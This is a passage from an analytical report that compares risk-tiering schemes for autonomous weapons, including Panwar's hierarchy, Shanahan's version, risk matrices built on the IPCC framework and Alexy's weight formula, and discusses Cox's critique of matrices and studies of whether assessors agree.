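To check the hierarchy, Panwar applied it to more than 25 existing weapons and seven notional or generic systems. The values came from public sources or, where those ran out, from "reasonable assumptions". Panwar published ten results, one for each class, of which six concern named or identifiable weapons. Three of them show the rules at work:

- Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, is fully autonomous but purely defensive, so it is Medium.
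- The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone, is offensive and lethal but semi-autonomous, so it is also Medium.
- The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive to its target, is fully autonomous, offensive and lethal, so it is High.

Iron Dome and the TB2 are both at the Medium level, but for unrelated reasons. Iron Dome's testers need to know whether its software can distinguish a rocket from an aircraft, whereas much more depends on the judgement of the crew who approve strikes when the weapon is a TB2. A single set of rules for the Medium level would have to cover both the software's accuracy and the crew's judgement.

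#### How autonomous is the Kargu-2?

The Kargu-2's High rating depends on the UN report about its use in Libya, but the evidence for that use is thin. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* notes that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) quotes the report as saying that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", but notes that the report does not say for certain that they killed anyone.

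People watching from the ground could not have settled the question, because "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one" (UNIDIR, *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*). Manufacturers' claims about artificial intelligence are not good evidence either, since companies have an interest in exaggerating.

Panwar concedes that outsiders may be unable to observe a weapon's autonomy and that a software change can easily alter it, so only the developer or user knows the true risk level. The Kargu-2 would be Medium if a person approved each strike and High if nobody did. It would be Unacceptable if it searched for people. Panwar set aside reports, later refuted, that it could recognise faces. The UN's account might be enough to classify it as Unacceptable, because the account describes the drones hunting down retreating fighters, and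 Panwar's definition of human targeting includes combatants as a class. The definition would not apply if the drones were attacking vehicles.

Some drones change risk level in flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" modules, which Ukrainian firms sell to counter Russian jamming. A person flies the drone until the link fails, and the software then completes the attack. In Panwar's hierarchy, the enemy's jamming moves the drone from Medium to High risk. Assessors could avoid this by classifying each weapon at the highest level it can reach. But if a software update can make a drone fully autonomous, they would have to decide whether to count only its current modes.

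#### What the trial can establish

The exercise shows that one expert could assign each weapon to a class. Panwar calls the hierarchy a useful tool "subject to further refinement" and accepts that some values may be wrong. But the exercise did not test whether weapons at higher levels cause more unintended engagements or civilian deaths. That would require data from accidents, trials or combat, which Panwar did not use.

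### Identical values, different levels

Two of the ten published results contradict each other. Panwar gives the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an American uncrewed aircraft, and a drone swarm that Israel used against Hamas the same five values: swarm, fully autonomous, offensive, non-nuclear and lethal. But Panwar rates the Valkyrie High and the Israeli swarm Medium. Under Panwar's own rule, all armed swarms should be High.

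This may be a slip, since the Israeli swarm is the example for a network's sensors and launchers, and Panwar may have meant to record it as network-centric. But correcting the entry would not solve the problem, because the swarm would then have the same five values as a network's decision node, which has a different level, High. The levels differ because the assessor is looking at different parts of a network, and none of the five parameters specifies which part. The five parameters therefore do not determine the level. A sixth, with values for a sensor, a decision node, a launcher and a complete weapon, would fix this.

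Sensors also probably do not belong on a lower level than the node they serve. Panwar argues that rigorous testing should be enough to control errors in object recognition, and that autonomy in the decision to fire is much more dangerous. However, if a sensor misidentifies a civilian excavator as an enemy tank, a node that works perfectly may still order an attack on it. Recognition can also fail badly outside test conditions, as it did in Shaya's radar experiment. A sensor that feeds a fully autonomous node needs tests at least as strict as those for the node.

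### How much do the parameters capture?

Of the four factors in this report, the hierarchy covers the target best. Target type is a parameter, and whether a weapon searches for people or objects can decide whether it is banned. But the parameter does not separate objects that are military by nature from those that become military through use. A weapon that attacks warships and one that attacks requisitioned trucks would both count as lethal.

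Predictability affects a weapon's level mainly through online learning and swarms. Panwar describes the approach as based on effects, meaning that a system is riskier if its malfunction would do more damage. But the test for "unpredictable" is technical and covers only weapons whose critical functions keep learning after testing, not those that receive tested software updates. A ship's gun could therefore move from Medium to Unacceptable because of harmless online learning, while a weapon with frozen software would keep its level even in terrain where it has not been tested.

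Assessors also do not record how well a developer has trained or tested a weapon. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software trained on more than 800,000 image frames. At the speed of a cinema film, those frames would last just over nine hours, though the comparison is rough because well-chosen still images can be more varied than continuous film. A regulator would want to know what the frames showed, but the answer would not affect the missile's place in the hierarchy.

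The hierarchy omits duration of use and operating environment. The anti-radar munition is rated High because, like the Kargu-2, it is platform-centric, fully autonomous, offensive, non-nuclear and lethal. Its rating is the same whether it is used for 20 minutes over the sea or for six hours over the town, although a wrongful strike is far more likely in the second case.

The environment has some indirect influence, because Panwar lowers the level of defensive weapons partly on the assumption that they operate over friendly territory. But friendly territory can be crowded, and air defences often protect cities. IHL does not treat defence as a separate case either, since Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or ...". The number of civilians nearby would be a more accurate criterion than whether a weapon is defensive.

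### Can rules of engagement fill the gap?

Panwar would probably reply that commanders should deal with time and place when they use a weapon, not when they classify it. In Panwar's example, suitable rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force) would stop an army from using an autonomous weapon to find terrorists among civilians if it was designed to destroy tanks in an empty desert. Panwar also expects the human who writes the target description to include limits on time and area. On this view, a responsible force would forbid the six-hour flight over the town.

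This division of labour is sensible up to a point. When engineers begin designing a munition, nobody knows everywhere it will be used, but they still need to know how strictly regulators will review it. Commanders know much more about a particular town than the people who classify weapons do. In their survey of military AI, Wood and colleagues argue that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter far more.

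Panwar hopes that the hierarchy will help states reach agreement, but leaving flight time to rules of engagement makes that harder, because states often keep these rules secret and can change them from one operation to the next. Two states could agree that the munition is High risk without knowing that one allows it to fly for 20 minutes and the other for six hours.

Panwar's approach also assumes that armed forces act responsibly, on the grounds that assuming misuse or negligence would discourage the development of smart weapons that could be better than dumb ones. That concern is fair, but careful armed forces are the most likely to limit flights over towns without being asked, so a common set of tiers matters more for forces that are careless or under pressure.

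If rules of engagement can limit when and where a weapon is used, it is unclear why they could not also limit its targets. An order could forbid using a weapon against people just as it could forbid using it over a town. One answer is that designers build the target profile into the weapon, whereas the place depends on the mission. This is true of some weapons, but crews can often choose which signals or objects a weapon attacks. They can also change its autonomy, which Panwar treats as a dominant parameter, with a switch. The hierarchy already depends on users' choices, so classifying weapons as built does not fully explain why it leaves out duration and environment.

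Adding duration and environment as parameters, with two values each, would increase the number of combinations from 108 to 432, and Panwar would need more rules of thumb to reduce them. A conditional tier would be simpler. The munition could be High risk for short flights over areas without civilians, and Unacceptable for any use beyond those limits. Rules of engagement could then set tighter limits for a particular mission, but not looser ones.

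### Shanahan's version

Shanahan's hierarchy also has five levels, but assessors assign a system to one by answering a series of questions. They first separate weapons from decision support systems. They then separate weapons that pose excessive risks from those that are permitted, and classify the permitted ones as High or Medium. Critical and non-critical decision support systems make up the last two levels.

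Shanahan differs most from Panwar on weapons that target people. Shanahan's main example of excessive risk is AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons that learn in use could also fall into that category, but other autonomous weapons, "even those with lethal capabilities", would normally be rated High or Medium. Panwar's scheme would therefore ban a drone that hunts enemy soldiers without human approval, while Shanahan's would probably only require stricter controls.

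Shanahan's top level also depends on opinion. It holds weapons that the "overwhelming number of states and militaries" believe nobody should use or develop, either permanently or for a set period. Requiring wide support is realistic, since a ban without it would achieve little. But the level cannot help governments decide what to ban, because a weapon enters it only after they agree. If most governments came to tolerate online learning, weapons that use it could drop to a lower level without becoming any safer.

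Unlike in Panwar's scheme, assessors would ask whether a weapon's effects are reversible and would directly assess its predictability, reliability and explainability. Assessors could then distinguish a well-tested recognition system from a poorly tested one, which Panwar's parameters do not allow. However, Shanahan does not explain how much a poor result on any of these features should count.

Shanahan also considers a universal framework that ignores operational context neither feasible nor advisable. This allows the same munition to be treated differently over the sea and over the town. But the list of contextual factors includes urgency, operational imperatives and the consequences of missed opportunities, and does not explicitly mention nearby civilians or hours of use. Several of the listed factors could be reasons to accept more danger. If an urgent need to destroy the radar lowered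 the munition's level, the town's residents would be at no less risk. A scheme should record military need separately, as a possible reason for accepting a high risk.

### Other ways to define what needs control

A much simpler scheme would sort weapons by autonomy alone. *A Coordinated Tier System for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sharma, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the G7 countries adopt standard tiers for levels of autonomy, which would give governments a common vocabulary. But if Iron Dome and the Kargu-2 both operated without human approval, they could be placed in the same tier, even though Iron Dome intercepts rockets and the Kargu-2 may attack people. Panwar's additional parameters at least separate them.

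Other proposals move away from classifying whole weapons by their labels. One uses software behavior to define which systems need extra oversight, and another examines each autonomous capability inside a weapon.

#### Defining the regulated class by behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "fully autonomous" because a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-controlled modes while in service. Their definition covers systems that need machine learning and contribute to decisions on lethal force, whether or not a human oversees them. It addresses risks such as unpredictable escalation of a conflict, worsening performance after deployment and failure in unfamiliar environments.

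A drone with a last-mile module would qualify if its targeting relied on machine learning, whether or not it was being jammed. The definition also covers advisory systems, which Panwar places below all weapons, but it doesn't sort the systems it covers into tiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to develop shared testing standards, including performance thresholds for unfamiliar conditions, to decide how strict oversight should be. Governments would test their own weapons, so they wouldn't have to reveal sensitive details.

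Of the four factors, this approach captures predictability best. It covers part of the operating environment because it includes software that fails in new surroundings, but it doesn't account for whether civilians are present. The target matters only to the extent that the system contributes to lethal force. Duration of use is not covered, since the decline in performance after deployment occurs over months in service rather than hours in the air.

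The definition leaves out weapons with simple radar seekers, such as the Harpy. If engineers added a neural network to help the anti-radar munition reject civilian transmitters, it would qualify for extra oversight even though it might be safer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would answer that existing rules already cover the older weapons and that neural networks fail in ways the rules' writers did not anticipate. That justifies extra tests for the network, but it does not make the simpler munition safe to use over a town.

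#### Assessing capabilities inside a weapon

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), a policy note published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapons. Governments usually classify weapons by munition (such as chemical or nuclear), delivery method or purpose, and engineers can add autonomy to weapons in almost any of these categories. Path planning for a robot is mostly uncontroversial, while using facial recognition to find human targets is deeply controversial, so calling a weapon "autonomous" reveals little about its risks.

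Conn and colleagues propose two kinds of database. A public, international one would describe each capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Developers would keep a longer and probably confidential record for each weapon, which would also list its components, the risks at every stage from design to deployment, and the people responsible. They take aviation as their model, where crash investigators look for failures throughout an aircraft's life.

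The worked example is facial recognition, which a weapon could use in several ways. It might fire only when a particular person appears in front of it, pick that person out in a public place, or attack everyone with a certain characteristic, such as wearing glasses. The developer's record would cover whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and what a recognition rate of 96% means. It would also note that a person who makes a decision before the weapon finds its target is assuming that the context will not change in the meantime.

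These questions address all four factors, though unevenly. The intended uses describe the target, and the testing entries describe predictability. The deployment entry covers risks during use and whether the data suit the operating environment. Duration is addressed only by the assumption that the context stays the same, with no limit on how long a user may rely on it.

| Factor | Panwar | Shanahan | Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Conn and colleagues |
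|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Online learning and swarms | Also reliability and explainability | The main concern | Test questions and interactions between capabilities |
| Target | People, lethal or non-lethal | Lethal or non-lethal | Only whether lethal force is involved | Intended uses |
| Duration of use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Operating environment | Indirectly, through defensive use | General "context" | Performance in unfamiliar conditions | Deployment questions |

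Examining a weapon's components would also help with Panwar's network problem, because assessors would evaluate the sensor and the decision node separately. Conn and colleagues warn that an error in one component can have a domino effect on others, and they want developers to record how capabilities interact. For example, a navigation system may be harmless by itself, but it allows a drone with facial recognition to pursue a person.

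Conn and colleagues would flag high-risk capabilities, but the long record does not produce a decision because they offer no rule for combining the flags or determining when a weapon becomes unacceptable. A busy official might prefer one of Panwar's five levels to eleven categories of information for every capability. The official could use both if the developer's record stated the weapon's longest permitted flight and permitted operating areas, and the weapon kept its level only within those limits.

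## Can a risk matrix set the tiers, and would two assessors agree?

A scheme that records several factors needs a rule for combining them into one tier. Blanchard and colleagues propose a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each pairing of likelihood and severity of harm. The matrix can take account of time and place, which the five-level hierarchy leaves out. But assessors have to estimate likelihood and severity first, and two people can reach very different estimates for the same weapon.

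### A framework from climate science

Blanchard and colleagues adapt a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to assess climate risks. They argue that the two problems are alike, because in both the size of the risk depends on local conditions and on many factors that affect each other. The framework divides risk into four parts:

- Hazard is whatever could cause the harm. For an autonomous weapon, this includes learning in use, poor target recognition and a large warhead.
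- Exposure covers the people and things within the weapon's reach, such as civilians, soldiers, bridges and groundwater.
- Vulnerability is what makes them likely to suffer. Some residents cannot afford to leave a war zone, and others depend on medical devices that a strike could disrupt.
- Response covers measures that reduce the risk, such as remote deactivation, outside audits and geofencing (software that keeps a weapon inside a set area).

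Vulnerability is a factor that the hierarchies of Panwar and Shanahan lack. Two towns may have the same number of residents, but cutting the power does much more harm in the one whose hospital has no generator.

The four factors in this report fit into the framework as follows:

| Factor | Place in the framework |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Hazard |
| Target | Hazard, through how well the weapon recognises targets, and exposure, through what it can reach |
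| Duration of use | Hazard if the weapon runs for long, and response if a time limit stops it |
| Operating environment | Exposure and vulnerability |

Duration appears twice because Blanchard and colleagues list long operation as a hazard and time limits as a response. An assessor could therefore credit the anti-radar munition twice for one safeguard, a 20-minute shut-off.

The parts also interact. For example, jamming might disable remote deactivation, and the munition would then still be flying when the schools below it opened. Blanchard and colleagues call this chain reaction "cascading". They also want assessors to consider risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to field it before testing is complete, and the risk that overly strict rules would block weapons that could improve compliance with IHL.

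### How the matrix works

Assessors use this analysis to choose a level of severity and a likelihood between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). All four parts influence severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. The two choices lead to one of four ratings. Blanchard and colleagues present the following matrix as a starting point, not a finished method:

| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
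|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

A major harm with a likelihood of 0.15 falls in the top left cell of the matrix and is rated Low, while a light harm with a likelihood of 0.9 is rated High. If these ratings alone set the tiers, a weapon that occasionally causes major harm would face looser rules than one that regularly causes light harm.

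An adjustment for weak evidence can change this order. Blanchard and colleagues ask assessors to judge whether the knowledge behind each likelihood is strong, medium or weak, based on the available data, the soundness of the assumptions and how far experts agree. They suggest that assessors could move a weakly supported likelihood up one band. If the evidence about the major harm is weak, its likelihood moves to the 0.2–0.4 band and its rating rises from Low to High. The light harm is already in the highest likelihood band, so its rating stays at High.

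This gives an army a reason to test its weapons, since better evidence can lower the rating. It also makes the rating depend on how strictly an assessor judges the evidence. A serious harm in the lowest band would move from Negligible to High, skipping Low, if an assessor called the evidence weak.

### Weighing the risk against the military benefit

The matrix rates the size of a risk but does not determine whether anyone should accept it. To decide that, Blanchard and colleagues use risk appetite, the amount of risk that a community will take to pursue its aims. They estimate it with the Weight Formula, which the legal philosopher Robert Alexy devised for conflicts between principles.

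The formula compares a principle that a weapon threatens, such as distinction, with an interest that the weapon serves, such as national security. In words, assessors multiply the degree to which the weapon interferes with the principle by the principle's general importance. They then divide the result by the importance of the military benefit in the situation, multiplied by the general importance of the interest behind it:

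W_xy = (I_x × W_x) / (C_y × W_y)

Here x is the threatened principle and y is the competing interest. I_x is the degree of interference with the principle, which depends largely on the risk rating, and C_y is the importance of the benefit in this case. W_x and W_y are the general values the community gives to the principle and the interest. A high result favours protecting the principle, so the community should tolerate less risk. Assessors could then find the weapon broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions or unacceptable.

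Suppose assessors score each quantity as 1, 2 or 4. They give the six-hour flight over the town a 4 for interference and the destruction of the radar a 2 for importance, and they value the principle of distinction and the interest in national security equally. The result is 2, which favours protecting the residents. If a government insists that the radar is vital and raises the importance score to 4, the result falls to 1, a tie. If it also gives national security twice the general value of distinction, the result is 0.5, which favours the attack even though the danger to the town has not changed.

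Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign such numbers. They point out that states have no established regulatory framework for autonomous weapons and don't agree on how risky they are, so any numbers could look arbitrary. They would leave the choice to a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, though they admit it is hard to define the "international community" whose values should count. The formula therefore requires governments to state their trade-offs openly but doesn't determine which ones they should accept.

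Some trade-offs are not open to governments. For example, no military advantage can justify aiming an attack at civilians. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless use distinction, which forbids such attacks, as their example of a principle to be balanced, and say only that a low result would never eliminate the principle. The formula would be safer if assessors applied it only to uses that already comply with IHL, to decide how strict any extra controls should be.

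### How a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

The two worked cases also show a more basic problem. Blanchard and colleagues do not attach quantities to their severity levels, so suppose that a major harm destroys 200 civilian homes and a light one destroys three. Multiplying by the likelihood gives the expected loss:

Major harm: 200 × 0.15 = 30 homes, rated Low

Light harm: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 homes, rated High

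The harm with the lower rating has an expected loss about 11 times as large.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such errors are a general weakness of the method. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which involves Military Standard 882C, an American standard for the safety of military systems. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the larger leak is more severe, so its overall risk is rated High and the smaller leak's Medium. Yet the smaller leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger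 one.

Matrices can also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. In the earlier wrongful-trigger calculation, a 20-minute flight had a 0.03% chance of a wrongful strike over the sea and an 18% chance over the town. Both probabilities fall in the 0–0.2 band, so if a wrongful strike would do serious harm, both flights are rated Negligible, although a wrongful strike is more than 500 times as likely over the town.

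#### When severe harms are rare

Cox's most striking result concerns hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls. For these, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that random choices would rank the risks better. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, a matrix divides each at 0.5, and every hazard follows this rule:

frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated Medium overall, because its severity is high and its frequency is low. Its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with severity and frequency both at 0.375 is rated Low, but its risk is higher, at about 0.14. Among hazards whose severity and frequency add up to 0.75, as in both examples, every Medium hazard is less risky than every Low one.

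With weapons too, the worst accidents may often be the rarest, because designers and commanders try hardest to prevent them. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) examined how much this pattern matters in practice by testing a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix still ranked the real infections in the right order across its categories, although its Low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a wrong order only after adding invented data points that followed the trend in the real ones. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

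#### Why better colouring is not enough

Cox also worked out which ratings a consistent matrix can contain. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions for consistency. Every risk in the highest category must exceed every risk in the lowest. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a hazard straight from the lowest category to the highest. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least in the highest and lowest categories. Therefore, every cell in the left column and the bottom row must have the lowest rating, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom may have the highest.

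The matrix of Blanchard and colleagues breaks this rule in one cell, where it rates an unlikely major harm Low instead of Negligible. Correcting that cell would make its ratings of rare disasters even more lenient. Cox's theorem assumes that risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, so a regulator who wants extra protection against disasters has a good reason to depart from the rule.

Even a matrix that satisfies all three conditions will misrank some hazards. Combinations of likelihood and severity with the same expected loss form a curve when plotted. The cells have straight edges, so the curve has to pass through cells with different ratings.

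### Proposed repairs

The wide lowest band is the easiest fault to fix. Regulators could separate the short flight over the sea from the one over the town by using bands that grow by a constant factor, such as below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and above 10%. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in which labels showing this kind of growth helped readers, although matrices did not always convey risks better than plain text.

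Another fix changes what assessors enter in the matrix. The meteorologists Taggart and Wilke (2025) point out in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that treating each severity level separately can hide a danger spread across several levels. They ask forecasters to estimate the likelihood of each level "or worse", mark a cell for each, and issue the highest warning among the marked cells.

Suppose a flight has a 14% chance of light harm, 14% of moderate harm, 14% of serious harm and 14% of major harm. If assessors look up each of these in the matrix of Blanchard and colleagues, the highest rating is Low. With the method of Taggart and Wilke, the result is High:

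| Severity | Likelihood of this level or worse | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 56% | Low |
| Moderate | 42% | High |
| Serious | 28% | High |
| Major | 14% | Low |

The method needs clearly defined levels and a probability for each. Weather services can supply both and can check a forecast against the rain that fell. Armed forces often don't investigate what their strikes did to civilians, so they would have much less to check their estimates against.

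Blanchard and colleagues also mention that assessors could replace the cells with continuous scales and show their uncertainty as a band, or use fuzzy sets, which let a case belong partly to two neighbouring categories. Continuous scales remove the sudden jumps at the edges of cells, but people still have to decide how severe a harm would be.

Krisper would replace matrices with calculations based on ranges and probability distributions. This avoids the errors that come from sorting risks into cells, but a calculation can still leave out an important factor. It also needs figures that an army may not have, such as how many objects resembling the target there will be in an enemy town. If those figures are guesses, a precise-looking result could mislead a commander more than a coarse rating would.

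### Would two assessors agree?

Even with a flawless matrix, assessors who disagreed about the inputs would arrive at different tiers. Cox warns that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk, and Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that reports "significant variation between raters".

Two assessors can use the same evidence, read the matrix correctly and still disagree, partly because a matrix may not specify what the likelihood refers to. Blanchard and colleagues do not say whether it is the chance of harm in one strike, one mission or a whole war. If a weapon has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in each strike, an assessor who considers a single strike will call the risk Negligible. Another who considers 100 strikes will put the chance of at least one such harm at 63% and call the risk Extreme.

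#### The CSET experiment

In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) tested whether people agree when they classify AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran the experiment after developing four frameworks with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks, and they made 1,831 classifications from short written descriptions. The systems included a credit-scoring tool, a program that plays the board game Go, and Aegis, a warship system that shoots down ballistic missiles.

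Participants used frameworks A, B and C to rate a system's autonomy and its impact. The three frameworks differed mainly in how they described autonomy. A used high, medium, low and none, while B used significant, some and minimal. C used "action", "decision" and "perception", according to what the system could do without a person. Framework D covered nine characteristics, including the system's data, users and sector.

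Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level experts had chosen. With Framework C, 44% of classifications were both consistent and accurate. With Framework D, 51% were consistent and 48% were accurate, but D's higher percentages came from its extra characteristics, and the two frameworks were almost equal on autonomy and impact alone.

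Participants found impact much easier to judge than autonomy. Those who used Framework C rated impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. Assessors may therefore disagree when they use hierarchies such as Panwar's, in which a weapon's autonomy largely determines its level.

A summary rubric, a table of all the levels, also helped, though Aiken tested its effect only with Framework A. Participants without the rubric matched the experts in 43% of their ratings, significantly less often than those who had it.

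The 65% threshold may sound demanding, but it allows a lot of disagreement between individuals. Suppose 65% of assessors choose High and the other 35% choose Medium. The chance that two assessors picked at random will agree is:

0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, or about 55%

Aiken also measured agreement between pairs directly. It ranged from 94% for the impact of Aegis to 28% for the autonomy of two systems, one that spots people in distress at sea and one that checks the quality of face images. The 28% came from Framework A, which had four levels of autonomy, so random guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

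#### What the experiment can show about military assessors

Trained assessors would have manuals and test results, and probably weeks to do the work. Aiken's participants had a paragraph about each system and took just under 11 minutes on average for the whole survey. Eleven US government employees also took part and matched the experts in 58% of their ratings, compared with 52% for the main group. A sample of eleven is too small to show whether professional experience helps.

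The experiment included only one weapon and did not cover how long a system runs or whether civilians are nearby, so it gives no agreement rate for two of the four factors. Its accuracy measure is also imperfect because the experts sometimes disagreed and had to settle on a joint answer.

Assessors agreed more when a framework described what a system does without a person than when it called the system's autonomy "high" or "medium". This finding is more likely to apply elsewhere, although Framework C also had shorter definitions than A, which may explain part of the difference.

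#### Later studies of raters

More recent research shows that experts agree fairly well on some tasks and very poorly on others. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act into three categories. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the raters had similar professional backgrounds, so they may have made the same mistakes, and they were sorting legal requirements rather than AI systems.

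*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same calibrated rubric, but their reliability scores were between 0.087 and 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal. Interviews showed that they had different ideas of good care. One put safety first, while another put more weight on keeping the patient engaged. A rubric cannot remove that kind of disagreement, and military assessors might divide in a similar way if some gave priority to civilians and others to their own troops.

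Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched or tracked 78 employees of a large industrial company as they classified AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Many struggled with terms such as "safety component", and participants opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. Several misclassified systems because they considered how someone might misuse them instead of their intended purpose. The study did not measure whether participants agreed with each other. Unless a scheme specified which uses to consider, assessors of the anti-radar munition could also wrongly consider misuse instead of intended purpose, or the reverse.

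The lower tiers may be especially hard to tell apart. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested software that assigned AI systems to the EU AI Act's four risk levels. The software's F1 score was 0.85 for high-risk systems but 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk systems, two levels that the Act does not clearly separate.

None of these studies tested military assessors on weapons. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) is developing risk assessments for AI-enabled weapons with defence practitioners in a project that runs until June 2028, according to PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*. A useful test would be to give several teams the same weapon file and mission plan, have them assign tiers separately, and compare the results.

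### Three ways to combine the factors

A risk matrix has only two inputs, so assessors must merge predictability, target, duration and environment into two ratings before using it. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, notes that matrices become cumbersome with more than two inputs. Assessors could instead score each factor and combine the scores directly.

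Suppose assessors score each factor from 1 (safest) to 4 (most dangerous). The anti-radar munition gets 2 for predictability and 1 for its target, because a military radar is military by nature. It gets 1 for a 20-minute flight and 4 for a six-hour one, and 1 for the open sea and 4 for the town. These scores are invented, as are the three rules for turning them into tiers:

- Under the additive rule, a total of 4–7 is Low, 8–10 is Medium, 11–13 is High and 14–16 is Unacceptable.
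- Under the worst-factor rule, the highest single score sets the tier, from 1 for Low to 4 for Unacceptable.
- Under the mixed rule, a 4 for predictability or target is Unacceptable by itself. A 4 for both duration and environment is also Unacceptable, while a 4 for environment alone is High and a 4 for duration alone is Medium. In all other cases the total decides.

| Use | Total | Additive rule | Worst-factor rule | Mixed rule |
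|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, 20 minutes | 5 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Sea, six hours | 8 | Medium | Unacceptable | Medium |
| Town, 20 minutes | 8 | Medium | Unacceptable | High |
| Town, six hours | 11 | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

#### Adding the scores

Because the rule adds the scores, a good score can make up for a bad one. The six-hour flight over the town is not banned because the munition has a clearly military target and fairly predictable software. If engineers improved the software enough to lower its predictability score to 1, the total would fall to 10 and the tier to Medium. Yet halving the error rate in the earlier calculation would still leave an 83% chance of a wrongful strike.

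Six hours over the sea and 20 minutes over the town also get the same total risk score, although a wrongful strike is about 30 times as likely over the town. Krisper explains that such scores only rank things. The step from 1 to 2 may not be the same increase in danger as the step from 3 to 4, so the sum has no clear meaning.

Multiplying scores can also let one offset another. Krisper criticises an engineering method that multiplies a fault's severity by other scores, including one for how easily people can detect it. If the fault is easy to detect, the result can be much lower even though the fault would do just as much damage. In a military scheme, a good score for human supervision could similarly lower the result for a weapon with a large warhead.

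Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, warns that priority scores can lead to poor choices when the benefits of different measures are correlated. For example, live supervision and remote deactivation might each improve the munition's score, but one jammed radio link would disable both.

#### Letting the worst factor decide

Under the worst-factor rule, a safe feature cannot offset a dangerous one. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons works this way, since it would prohibit any weapon that fails the test, whatever its other merits. The EU's AI Act comes close. In the decision tree Schnitzer and colleagues built from it, a single listed use can make a system high-risk, although the Act allows some exceptions.

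The drawback of the worst-factor rule is that one bad score can outweigh everything that makes a use safe. The rule bans a six-hour flight over the open sea, where the chance of a wrongful strike was only 0.6%, and puts it in the same tier as a six-hour flight over the town. A commander would then have no incentive to choose the safer place.

A rule can also err in the opposite direction by requiring several bad features at once. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a model for assessing attacks on an enemy's AI systems. One of its rules calls for measures to reduce civilian harm when the expected harm is severe and its probability is at least 0.75. A severe harm with a probability of 0.7 would not trigger that rule, although a serious harm of that likelihood is Extreme in the matrix of Blanchard and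 colleagues.

#### Mixing the two

The mixed rule gives the most sensible order here because it treats duration and environment together. A long flight is far more dangerous where there are many look-alikes, and adding separate scores for duration and environment doesn't capture this. Panwar's hierarchy is also mixed, since some of its rules of thumb override all the other parameters.

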